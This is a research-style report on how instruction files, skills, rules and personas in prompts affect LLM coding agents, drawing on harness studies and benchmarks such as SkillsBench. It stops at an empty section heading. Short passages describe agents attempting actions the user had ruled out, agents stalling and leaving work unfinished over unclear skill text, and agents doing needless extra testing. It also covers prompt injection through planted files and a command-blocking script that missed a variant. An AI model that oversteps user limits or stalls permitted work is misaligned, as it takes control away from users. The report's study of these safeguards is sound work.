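# Knowledge, Rules and Personas in Prompts: Their Effects on the Behaviour and Confidence of LLM Agents

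## What is added to a model's prompt and how it gets there

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text, one small piece at a time. An LLM agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a shell, a file editor or web search. People who want an agent to behave differently usually add text to the model's input, called the prompt, and rarely retrain the model. They might add facts about a project, a procedure, some house rules or a description of who the agent should be. This report calls all of this *supplied text*, meaning anything in the input that someone other than the model put there.

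Text added to a prompt is easy to write, but its effects are hard to predict. A page of instructions may help an agent finish more tasks, or only slow it down. It may change how the agent handles other people's files. It may also make the model more confident in its answers without making more of them correct, which would worsen its calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right). Working out which of these happened requires knowing what the model received, and the user sees only a small part of that.

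### One sequence of text

A model retains nothing between calls, so any information it uses must come from its training or its prompt. Software called the harness therefore builds a prompt for every step. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness sends the prompt, and the model returns either a finished reply or a request to run a tool, for example to print the contents of a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result (the tool output) to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message with no tool call.

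Harnesses mostly add to the prompt and seldom edit what is already there. Codex begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one so that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation. When a user changes the agent's permissions mid-session, Codex appends a message with the new permissions, and the prompt then contains both the old and new versions. The exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history of an overlong conversation with a shorter summary. After compaction, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rereads the project's main instruction file from disk and puts it back in the prompt. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation is not reinserted this way and can be lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

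Each message in the sequence has a role, a label for how much weight its content should have. Codex uses four roles, from most weight to least: system, developer, user and assistant. The assistant role is for the model's own earlier messages. The *system prompt* is the text that a developer places at the start of the input, in a role meant to outrank the user's. Roles affect how models weigh messages only because models learn a ranking in training, called the instruction hierarchy, which puts system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output.

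### From start-up to the first edit

Suppose a developer opens Codex CLI in a Python project that tracks stock in a warehouse, and asks for a new feature. Bolin's account, with some details from Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gives this order:

1. OpenAI's server opens the prompt with a system message. Definitions of the available tools follow, and then the instructions that OpenAI wrote for the particular model.
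2. The harness adds a message in the developer role about the sandbox: which folders the agent may write to, and when it must ask before running a command. Developers who have put instructions of their own in Codex's settings file get a second message in the same role.
3. A message in the user role carries the instruction files. An instruction file is a text file such as AGENTS.md that an agent reads at the start of every session. Codex joins the developer's personal file, which applies to all projects, to the project's own file, and wraps the text in a tag with the name INSTRUCTIONS.
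4. Another message in the user role names the working directory and the shell.
5. The developer's request arrives, again in the user role.
6. The model asks to see `inventory.py`. The harness appends that call and then the file's contents, as tool output. Other files follow in the same way.
7. The model calls the editing tool, and the first change reaches the disk.

So the request the developer just typed and the instruction file a colleague may have written last year arrive under the same label. The program code the agent is about to change arrives as tool output, which models learn to give the least authority.

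Claude Code follows much the same plan. Its system prompt, which users never see, comes first and takes up about 4,200 tokens (fragments of words) in the sample session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*. The system prompt ends with the project's git branch, status and recent commits. The contents of CLAUDE.md follow in a user message. Anthropic tells users that this file is context rather than enforced configuration and that strict compliance cannot be guaranteed. But Xu and Wu found that Claude Code introduces the file to the model more firmly, with a preamble about overriding default behaviour that ends "you MUST follow them exactly as written".

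Saved notes also load at the start of a session. Claude Code lets the model keep a file of what it learned in earlier sessions, such as corrections from the user, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first. Although the model wrote these notes, in a new session they are added to its prompt like any other outside text.

Procedures are usually added differently, as skills. A *skill* is a package of written procedure, sometimes with scripts and examples, that an agent loads for a kind of task. At start-up, Anthropic's Claude Code gives the model a one-line description of each skill, and it loads the full text only when the model uses that skill. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support skills, and eight of those nine delay loading the full text in the same way. With this design, a skill that the model never opens can affect its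 behaviour only through the description.

Harnesses agree less on where to put an instruction file. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, Mistral Vibe and the deliberately small Pi write AGENTS.md into the system prompt, while Gemini CLI and Hermes deliver a subfolder's file inside tool output when the agent touches something in that folder. The same sentence can therefore reach a model at the top, middle or bottom of the ranking, depending on the harness, so a result from one harness may not hold in another.

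The text written by a harness's makers also varies, even within a single harness. OpenCode keeps nine base prompts and picks one by the model's name. Hermes sends GPT, Gemini and several other model families extra paragraphs requiring them to use their tools, but never sends these to Claude. Anyone who compares two models in such a harness is also comparing two prompts. The text also changes quickly. Between April and July 2026, Mistral Vibe replaced an outright ban on committing code with instructions for committing it.

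### Facts, procedures, rules and personas

It helps to sort supplied text by what can go wrong with it. A *fact* states how something is, such as which folder holds the API handlers or which database the tests need, and it can be false. A *procedure* gives steps in order, and it can be sound but unsuited to the task. A *rule* demands or forbids something across tasks, such as never writing to the production database from tests, an example from Anthropic's *Give Claude context*. A rule is neither true nor false, so one can only ask whether the agent complies and whether complying does any good.

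A *persona* describes who the model should be, and most harnesses start their prompt with at least one line of it. The persona in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline with a loop of about a hundred lines, is a helpful assistant that can use a computer. In Aider it is an expert software developer, and in OpenCode's prompts for Claude and some other models it is "the best coding agent on the planet". Codex lets users choose between a friendly and a pragmatic personality.

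Persona files such as SOUL.md hold longer descriptions of a long-running agent's character and standing dispositions. OpenHands loads one into its system prompt and lets users replace it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, build a personal assistant around the same kind of file. They want an agent that serves one person for months to keep its identity while its tasks change, so they store the description of its identity separately from that of its current task.

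### What developers put in instruction files

Instruction files mix these kinds. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) searched 8,370 open-source repositories and found 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 (23%) of them. That share is a poor guide to software projects in general, because every repository already had contributions from coding agents and the search covered only the top folder of each.

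The researchers then sorted 332 of the files by hand into 16 categories, and a file could fall into several. Testing came up in 75.9% of the files, implementation details such as code style in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1%, and the commands for building and running the software in 63.0%. Security came up in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. About a quarter (24.1%) covered the agent's own role and behaviour or working with other AI tools, which is usually the closest these files come to a persona.

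The typical file is short, with a median of 335.5 words for Codex, 485 for Claude Code and 535 for GitHub Copilot. Files also tend to grow. Depending on the tool, between 59% and 67% of them had more than one commit, and of 100 later edits that the researchers read, 66 added instructions while at most 19 removed any. Files in company repositories may change less often. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 such repositories in which 73.8% of the files never changed after the first commit.

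### Rules, and descriptions that look like rules

Much of this content is phrased as commands, but Xu and Wu distinguish commands that set rules from those that describe the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and nothing in the code could make it false. "Use print() for progress messages" records how the code looked when someone wrote the line, so a reader can check it against the code. If the team later moves to Python's logging module, the line becomes wrong.

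The wording of a line does not always show whether it is a rule or a description. A team that wanted to get rid of logging could write the same sentence about print as a decision for new code, and then the old modules would be out of date. One practical test is to ask whether the author would correct the line or the code if the two disagreed. The author knows the answer, but the model has only the sentence and the modules, and it receives rules and descriptions in the same message, under the same role.

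### Measuring what a piece of text does

Researchers use *ablation* to find out what each part of a prompt does, because reading the prompt does not show this. They remove one element, leave the rest unchanged, and attribute the difference in results to that element.

Changing only the added text between runs takes some care. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagree, and ran Claude Code and Codex CLI on each with and without one added sentence about which to follow. They started every run from a fresh copy of the project and switched off Claude Code's saved notes so that nothing carried over between runs. They also had each disagreement occur in both directions, with the file asking for print in some projects and for logging in others. If the file had always asked for logging, a model's general tendency to write logging calls could have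 been mistaken for obedience to the file.

Two agents each worked on 40 projects, twice with the added sentence and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. Repetition matters because models pick each next piece of text partly at random, and an early difference can change what an agent does later. Without the added sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code in 20 of its 80 runs, spread across 12 projects. Those projects had 24 runs in total, so in four of them one run rewrote the code and the other did not, even though the setup was the same.

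A single pair of runs therefore proves very little. Take an agent that solves some task half the time, whatever the prompt. Run it once with a new instruction and once without, and in a quarter of such trials the instruction will seem to have rescued the task. Bigger samples shrink the error slowly. With a success rate *p* and *n* independent runs in each condition, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly

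$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, that comes to 14 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 770 runs per condition. Using the same tasks in both conditions helps, because a hard task then affects both. Repeating one task many times helps less than running the same number of different tasks, because the repeated runs all share that task's quirks. Xu and Wu allow for this by resampling whole projects, rather than single runs, when they compute their intervals.

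An ablation that removes a whole instruction file measures the effect of the file, but not which line caused it or whether any other 500 words would have had the same effect. The rest of the harness can also matter more than the text under study. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment by the software company LangChain that held the model fixed and changed only the harness configuration. The share of tasks completed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. Lin and colleagues, whose work Barbaste and colleagues summarise, had software improve a harness and then tested the parts separately. The gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the code that intervenes between steps, not from the system prompt alone.

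## Four views on how much to tell an agent

People who build agents disagree about how much text to give them. Some want to write more, because a model has no built-in information about how a particular team works. Others want to delete most of the text they have, because they wrote it for weaker models. A third group would move anything important out of the prompt and into code, and a fourth would first decide which source the model should rely on when two conflict. A company, and sometimes a single person, can hold several of these views at once.

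### Tell it more

A model learns from training how software is usually written, but not why a particular team keeps all its type definitions in one file or what two of its engineers agreed in a chat.

Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI makes this argument from experience in a post also titled *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). The post describes a product in which Codex wrote every line. Three engineers, later seven, started with an empty repository in August 2025 and had about a million lines of code five months later. Progress was slow at first, and Lopopolo blames an underspecified environment rather than the model. When a run failed, the engineers asked what the agent was missing and had Codex add it to the repository. They concluded that anything an agent cannot reach while it runs "effectively doesn't exist" for it. This includes decisions in Google Docs, chat threads and people's heads,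 which a new hire joining three months later would not know about either. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but it had no comparison project without the documents.

Agent makers build this advice into their products. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends CLAUDE.md for build commands, directory layout, coding conventions and team norms, and skills for procedures such as release checklists. In its documentation, Anthropic asks users to add what Claude "wouldn't discover on its own" and to make instructions concrete enough to verify, such as using two-space indentation.

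People who publish skills apply the argument to procedure. A skill can also contain knowledge that is newer than the model. OpenAI distributes one that moves a project to its GPT-6 models, following the steps in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra does not accept `none` as the setting for how much the model reasons, so one step is to switch projects that used it to `low`. The training data of a coding model trained before that change could not include it. SkillsBench measures how much skills help by running tasks with and without them.

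Even supporters expect limits. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, an essay on Martin Fowler's website, describes harnesses as an attempt to make explicit what human developers bring from experience, but says "they can only go so far".

### Tell it less

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote the announcement, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). He thinks Anthropic had been overconstraining its models through the system prompt and its own CLAUDE.md files and skills.

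Some of the evidence came from transcripts of Anthropic's own sessions. A single request could tell Claude both to leave documentation as appropriate and, partly in capitals, not to add comments. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted but had to think harder about the conflict before acting.

Anthropic wrote many of the old rules to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models, such as deleting files. It used to instruct Claude to write no comments by default, to keep any comment to one short line, and to create no planning documents unless the user asked for them. These instructions were wrong for users with other preferences and for very complex code that needs a longer explanation. Anthropic accepted the tradeoff because older models often wrote incorrect comments without them. In the new prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it and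 to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

The post revises five other habits as well:

| Earlier practice | Practice for the Claude 5 models |
|---|---|
| Give examples of how to use each tool | Design tools whose parameters suggest their use, such as a to-do status limited to pending, in progress or completed |
| Put all guidance in the system prompt | Move guidance on code review and verification into skills, and load some tool definitions only when Claude searches for them |
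| Repeat tool instructions in the system prompt and the tool description | Give them once, in the tool description |
| Have users save notes to CLAUDE.md | Let Claude save relevant notes automatically |
| Write plans and specifications as simple text files | Supply richer references, such as test suites, HTML mock-ups, existing code or grading rubrics |

The advice on examples reverses a standard recommendation. Shihipar argues that examples limit a new model to the kinds of solutions they show. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar calls the model "more imaginative than the examples we give it" and says prompts started short, grew as models got better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again.

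Anthropic also released a Claude Code command, `/doctor`, that trims a user's skills and CLAUDE.md following the post's advice. According to the post, a good CLAUDE.md briefly describes what the repository is for, spends most of its length on pitfalls in the code, and leaves out whatever Claude could learn by reading the files.

The 80% figure refers to the system prompt, which loads in every session, and some of the text moved into skills and tool descriptions. The post also doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error for "no measurable loss". Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, described the testing in an interview with Simon Willison, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The team mainly measures whether Claude fixes the bugs and passes the tests when the task is fully defined. It is still building tests for behaviour that irritates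 users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu said that the team is not completely confident that a given change to the prompt improves the output.

Wu's own argument for cutting is that a system prompt applies to every request, so an instruction that is right in 90% of cases will mislead the model in the other 10%. Anthropic used to tell Claude to always verify front-end changes, which wastes effort when a user wants a quick string replacement. The team replaced that instruction with an explanation that backend calls cannot fully show what a user will experience, so Claude should run the app after larger changes. Wu was not satisfied with that version either, because it doesn't define a large change.

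Anthropic limits the cut to its most capable models. Shihipar told Willison that Opus 4.8 was among them, while older models keep the full prompt.

OpenAI gives its customers similar advice. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that older prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed help staying on track, and that with GPT-5.5 this can narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal runs with coding agents, leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and recommends that developers remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerun the same tests.

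Provencher, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, gives an example of a once-useful instruction that is now harmful. Earlier models needed encouragement to run tests, but GPT-6 Astra runs them anyway, so the same encouragement now makes it run unnecessary tests. This is awkward in a shared repository, where contributors use different models and guidance that helps OpenAI's cheaper Sol or Luna may overconstrain Astra.

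Old rules also pile up, because people add one after each failure and get no signal when it is no longer needed. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) covers six weeks of work in a personal repository that three agent tools edited daily. The repository's AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in the first two weeks. One rule required agents to check the newest log entry first, because an agent had once quoted a decision that a later entry reversed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed that situation with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the rule and three times without, and the model read the newest entry first every time. Three runs per condition are too few to show that the rule is useless.

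### Do not rely on text

A model may not follow its prompt, whether the prompt is long or short. Anthropic recommends instruction files but calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen. Claude obeys a written ban most of the time, but it can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after opening a file in which someone has planted instructions (a prompt injection).

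The alternative is a hook, a piece of code that the harness runs at a fixed point in the session. For example, a team that wants to stop agents from overwriting its shared code history with a forced push can register a script to run before each tool call. When the model requests `git push --force`, the harness passes the request to the script, which detects the command and exits with code 2. The harness then blocks the call and returns the script's error message to the model. This works whether or not the model received the rule. Companies can put such hooks in centrally managed settings that individual developers cannot override.

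An agent may not follow even a user's direct instruction. Shihipar told Willison that Claude often attempts something the user has ruled out, because it is "very helpful and proactive", and that Claude Code's auto mode then catches it. Auto mode uses a second model to judge whether tool calls match what the user asked for, but Wu acknowledged that it does not catch everything.

Lopopolo extends the argument from disasters to ordinary code quality, writing, "When documentation falls short, we promote the rule into code". In the OpenAI project, the code in each business area is arranged in layers, from data types up to the user interface, and dependencies must follow that order. Linters, programs that scan code for violations, reject anything else. The team writes repair instructions into the linters' error messages, so the agent receives them only when it has broken the rule. The team leaves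 other choices open. For instance, it requires Codex to check the shape of incoming data but does not prescribe a library.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, would look first at what an agent can do. In one incident Jarmak discusses, the same failure could affect both a database and its recovery data. Jarmak argues that the possible damage depends on the agent's capabilities, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of them.

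Code checks can also fail, and they work only for rules that someone can write as a test. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a script that blocked dangerous commands by matching their text. It stopped all four attempted forced pushes, but it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and its pattern for one destructive Git command missed a version with an extra option in the middle.

### Tell it whom to believe

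On the remaining view, which source the model treats as authoritative matters more than how much text it is given. Suppose the warehouse project's AGENTS.md still contains an instruction to use print(), although the team has moved to logging. Cutting the file to a tenth of its length does not help if that line remains, and adding ten pages of accurate facts does not help if the model still ranks the file above the code. Xu and Wu tested the remedy this view suggests, a single sentence telling the model whether to follow the file or the code.

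Lopopolo reports that the OpenAI team first tried one big AGENTS.md, which turned into "a graveyard of stale rules" because agents could not tell which rules were still true. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi similarly writes that an agent treats its rule files and the project's documentation as ground truth, so an outdated statement can directly cause an error.

Better instruction-following may make this worse. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions and also more sensitive to what it finds in skills and files such as AGENTS.md. An unclear or conflicting line in a skill may cause the model to pause and leave work unfinished. OpenAI therefore "strongly" recommends auditing every file the model can reach. It also suggests telling the model that a user's explicit instructions take precedence over a skill's, and having it name the skill file and quote the line whenever a skill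 makes it stop or change course, so that the user can see the cause.

An instruction's placement also affects its authority. Claude Code adds the text of an output style file to the system prompt, and Anthropic advises using output styles sparingly because they carry more weight than CLAUDE.md, rules or skills. By default, a custom style also replaces Claude Code's standard engineering instructions, including the one to run tests before declaring work complete. A developer who only wanted to change the tone could lose that instruction without noticing.

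### Where the views are compatible

Sorting the text by kind resolves much of the disagreement. For example, the warehouse project's AGENTS.md might contain four lines. "All types live in `types.py`" is a local fact, and even those who want shorter prompts would keep it. They would delete or soften "Never write a comment longer than one line" because it makes a rule of what should be a judgement call. "Never force-push" belongs in a hook. For "Use print() for progress messages", someone has to decide whether the file or the code is right.

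Developers can also give an agent more knowledge without loading it all at the start. Lopopolo's team kept adding knowledge to its repository but held AGENTS.md to roughly 100 lines, which serve as a table of contents for a folder of longer documents. Anthropic followed the same principle when it moved review guidance into skills.

The companies that favour shorter prompts still want developers to include some information and rules. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asks developers to supply domain context, hard constraints, approval boundaries and success criteria. Its advice for GPT-5.5 reserves words like ALWAYS and NEVER for true invariants, such as safety rules and required output fields. A new model can also need text that its predecessor did not. GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions, so OpenAI offers new paragraphs to make it carry on with the task.

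### Where the views part

The views still differ over matters of fact that experiments can test:

1. Does a written procedure make an agent more successful, and does the gain shrink as models improve? People who write skills expect specialised procedure to help. Those who cut prompts expect detailed recipes to hold strong models back.
2. Do instruction files help on real projects, or mostly add cost? A study from ETH Zurich found no consistent gain in solved tasks.
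3. Does each extra rule weaken the others? Anthropic warns that a growing CLAUDE.md dilutes adherence to the instructions that matter. Yet Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no statistically significant effect of file length, ordering or conflicting instructions on compliance.
4. How often does an agent break a clear rule when no code enforces it? If this is rare, hooks are mainly for preventing disasters. If it is common, everyday conventions need them too.
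5. When supplied text contradicts the code, the user or what the model learned in training, which does the model follow, and can one sentence change that? The case for writing more facts down depends on the answer, because some of those facts will be wrong.
6. Does a persona change only how an agent sounds? OpenAI separates personality, which covers tone, from collaboration style, which covers when the agent asks questions, makes assumptions and checks its work. A persona that also altered accuracy or conduct would undermine that separation.
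7. Does added text raise a model's confidence by more than it raises its accuracy? The results that Anthropic and OpenAI give for shorter prompts cover evaluation scores, tokens and cost, and leave calibration open.

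## Whether written procedures make agents more successful

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without skills on 87 tasks, using 18 pairings of a model with a harness. Curated skills, which people had selected and reviewed, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Gains shrink when agents have to find a suitable skill themselves, and skills that agents write often bring no gain.

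### How SkillsBench works

The tasks are professional work, such as analysing hedge fund filings, scheduling machines in a factory or repairing a software build. Li and colleagues chose them from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. They estimate that a specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and longer for another 28. Each task runs in a container (an isolated software environment with fixed files) and has a reference solution and a test program, which alone determines whether a run passes.

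A skill that contained the answer would make the comparison worthless, so contributors had to write each skill for a class of problems and leave out the task's file names, constants and expected outputs. Automated checks searched for leaks. The task instructions never mention a skill, so the agent has to decide whether to open one.

There are three conditions:

- With no skill, the agent receives only the task.
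- With curated skills, it can also open the skills that belong to the task.
- With self-generated skills, one session writes skills without solving the task, and a fresh session then solves the task with only those skills available.

All 18 configurations ran each task three times in the first two conditions, for 9,396 runs. Only three configurations ran the self-generated condition.

Li and colleagues have revised SkillsBench, so older accounts of it give different figures. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 points to 40.6% in an earlier version with seven configurations. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) cites results in which self-generated skills brought no average benefit. This report uses figures from the latest version, in which curated skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 points and self-generated skills lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5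 points, compared with no skill.

### What curated skills add

All 18 configurations did better with curated skills, and every domain improved on average:

| Domain | Gain in points | No skill | Curated skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
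| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data. Models have seen far more code and mathematics, which would explain the smaller gains in those areas. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on SWE-Skills-Bench, a separate set of 490 software tasks, the average gain was limited and many skills did not change the pass rate.

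In one office task, the agent receives population and income data and must build an Excel workbook with pivot tables, which are summaries that the user can rearrange. Without a skill, agents loaded the data correctly but failed at the next step. Codex, for instance, reshaped the data by hand instead of creating pivot tables, so its workbook failed 10 of the 23 tests. The curated skill explains step by step how to create a pivot table with openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. With it, the pass rate rose from 1.9% (1 of 54 runs) to 40.7% (22 of 54).

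The average gain comes from selected tasks and unusually good skills, so it does not estimate what a typical skill does for a typical task. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which the conditions did not measurably differ, which favours a gain. The skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality score, against 6.2 for public skills in general. Li and colleagues also did not test agents with an equally long but irrelevant text, so they cannot rule out that some of the gain comes from having more context of any kind.

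Skills can also include working code, which may matter more than the prose around it. Bek and colleagues found that curated skills for investment management raised agents' average score from 0.366 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agents without skills also lacked the optimisation and risk tools that came with the curated skills. Scores rose by 0.278 in portfolio construction, where the skill included a tested solver, but did not rise for extracting standard figures from company filings, which models could already do fairly well.

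In SkillsBench, fewer skills and shorter documentation went with larger gains. Gains were 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, 10.1 on tasks with four or more, and 0.7 on the five tasks with the longest documentation. These groups contain different tasks, and nobody reran the same task with a shortened skill, so the comparison does not show that cutting a long skill would improve it.

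### Whether stronger models gain less

SkillsBench only weakly supports the expectation, among people who cut their prompts, that detailed procedures help strong models less. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness had the highest pass rate without skills, 51.5%, and still gained 15.8 points with them. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, 4.1 points. GLM 5.1, which started near the average, gained the most, 25.7 points.

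Gains in points also understate what skills do for strong models, which have fewer failures left to fix. Li and colleagues therefore compute a normalised gain as well, the share of failures that skills remove:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skill}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}$$

For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands this is 15.8 / 48.5, or about 33%, against an average of 25.5%.

Claude Opus 4.8 is a useful case because Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's system prompt for it and other models. In OpenHands, skills raised its pass rate by 8.4 points, compared with 11.1 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about six points, so the smaller gain could be noise rather than the start of a decline. The harness made a larger difference, since Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code.

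*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 10.9 points for GPT-6 Luna, a newer but small model, from the same benchmark's human-curated skills. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

### How a skill can make an agent fail

Thirteen of the 87 tasks went worse with curated skills. Li and colleagues compared the logs of runs with and without the skill and found three recurring patterns:

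- A heavy procedure crowds out a simple path. In a task on adaptive cruise control, the skill steered agents towards a more principled but heavier optimisation method when a simpler one could have produced a valid answer.
- A general recipe displaces a better strategy that the model would have used by default. This happened when agents scheduled exams and when they translated Python code into Scala.
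- The skill requires a tool that the agent cannot debug. In a task with the network-monitoring program Suricata, agents had to work within a brittle format and could get stuck before they had a correct result.

The logs are better evidence for these patterns than the pass rates. The largest drop, 7.4 points, is four runs out of 54, and with so few runs the margin of error on a difference can reach 19 points. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors state when a skill does not apply and include a lighter alternative.

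Dong and colleagues searched for harm more deliberately. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench with no skill, with the curated skill and with up to five public skills that had similar descriptions. They attributed a failure to a skill if another run of the same task passed without a skill or with a different one. They also looked for cases where both runs passed but the skill raised both token use and running time and more than doubled at least one of them. After removing duplicates and doubtful cases, they had 125 failures and 182 cases of increased token use and running time. These counts don't show how often skills cause harm. Some of the pairs may differ by chance, although the researchers inspected each remaining case by hand.

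In 82 of the 125 failures, the skill was on topic, but the agent got a required element wrong or left it out. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent divided by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so every value was a hundred times too small. In another task, the skill's example showed how to configure document retrieval but not the language model, and the agent omitted the model settings that the task required. Another 24 failures came from putting the work in the wrong place, often because the agent followed the project's usual layout instead of the path given in the task. Only two came from applying a skill outside its scope.

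Extra work from unnecessary procedure accounted for 114 of the 182 cost increases, and the text of the skill and its reference files accounted for 46. In 67 of the 114 cases, the largest group, the agent did excessive testing, debugging and checking after finishing the main work. This fits Provencher's observation that encouragement to run tests now makes GPT-6 Astra run unnecessary ones.

### When agents must find the right skill

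In SkillsBench, agents do little of the work of finding a skill. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also object that the benchmark's skills fit its tasks too closely. In one task, the agent must identify days of flooding at river gauges. The three skills provided explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds, and how to count the days. Together, they are almost a solution. Leak checks that look for file names and expected outputs would not catch this.

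Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and made the test more realistic in steps. For Claude Opus 4.6, each step lowered the pass rate:

| What the agent has | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load all of them | 55.4% |
| Curated skills, which it may load or ignore | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Search over the whole collection, curated skills included | 40.1% |
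| Search over the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% |
| No skill | 35.4% |

The agent often did not open the skills. It loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when they were directly available and in 31% when distractors were present. In the hardest setting, it loaded any skill in only 16% of runs. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 scored one or two points below their no-skill rates in that setting. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that poor skills mislead weaker models. But with about 250 runs per setting, a difference that small could be noise, and so could Claude's remaining gain of 3.0 points.

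The agent recovered some of the loss by adapting the skills it found to the task, provided the search had found something relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no curated skills, search and adaptation together raised Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

Having many skills to choose from may do less harm than having no suitable one. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100 but always included the right one. The share of opened skills that were right fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. Agents often opened the right skill along with many others. This result is hard to reconcile with the study by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude lost 7.7 points when a handful of distractors were added. The two studies used different models. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) so far describes only the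 design of a new test, which would compare hand-picked skills with an installed library across four harnesses, with and without memory from earlier work.

### What a skill changes in an agent's work

Jiang and colleagues also tested why skills help. They gave one group of agents a cleaned-up record of earlier successful and failed runs, a second group a skill that a model had distilled from the same runs, and a third group neither. Over 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded in 61.9% of cases with the skill, 59.1% with neither and 55.9% with the record. Agents with the skill did only slightly better than those with neither, but 6.06 percentage points better than those with the record (95% interval 0.76 to 11.36).

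A language model then compared the logs and labelled what the skill had done in each case. In 65.7% of cases, the skill served as a "procedural anchor", giving the agent a usable order of steps, a sequence of tools or a plan for checking the work. It mainly supplied knowledge that the agent lacked in only 4.5%. With the skill, failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, and wrong output formats from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm fell only slightly, from 8.3% to 7.4%. Skills also introduced a new type of failure, with agents misapplying or ignoring the guidance in 10.0% of cases.

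The 4.5% figure seems to conflict with Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026). *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* concludes that an expert's skill is valuable largely for content the model would not write itself, but the two studies used different kinds of skill. A model that distils a skill from agents' own runs can include only what came up in those runs, while an expert can add a method or data source that no agent would have tried. Guo and colleagues also treat both unfamiliar steps and unfamiliar facts as outside the model's own knowledge. An expert's procedure could therefore work as an anchor and still be valuable mostly where it differs from what the model would usually do.

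### Procedures that agents write for themselves

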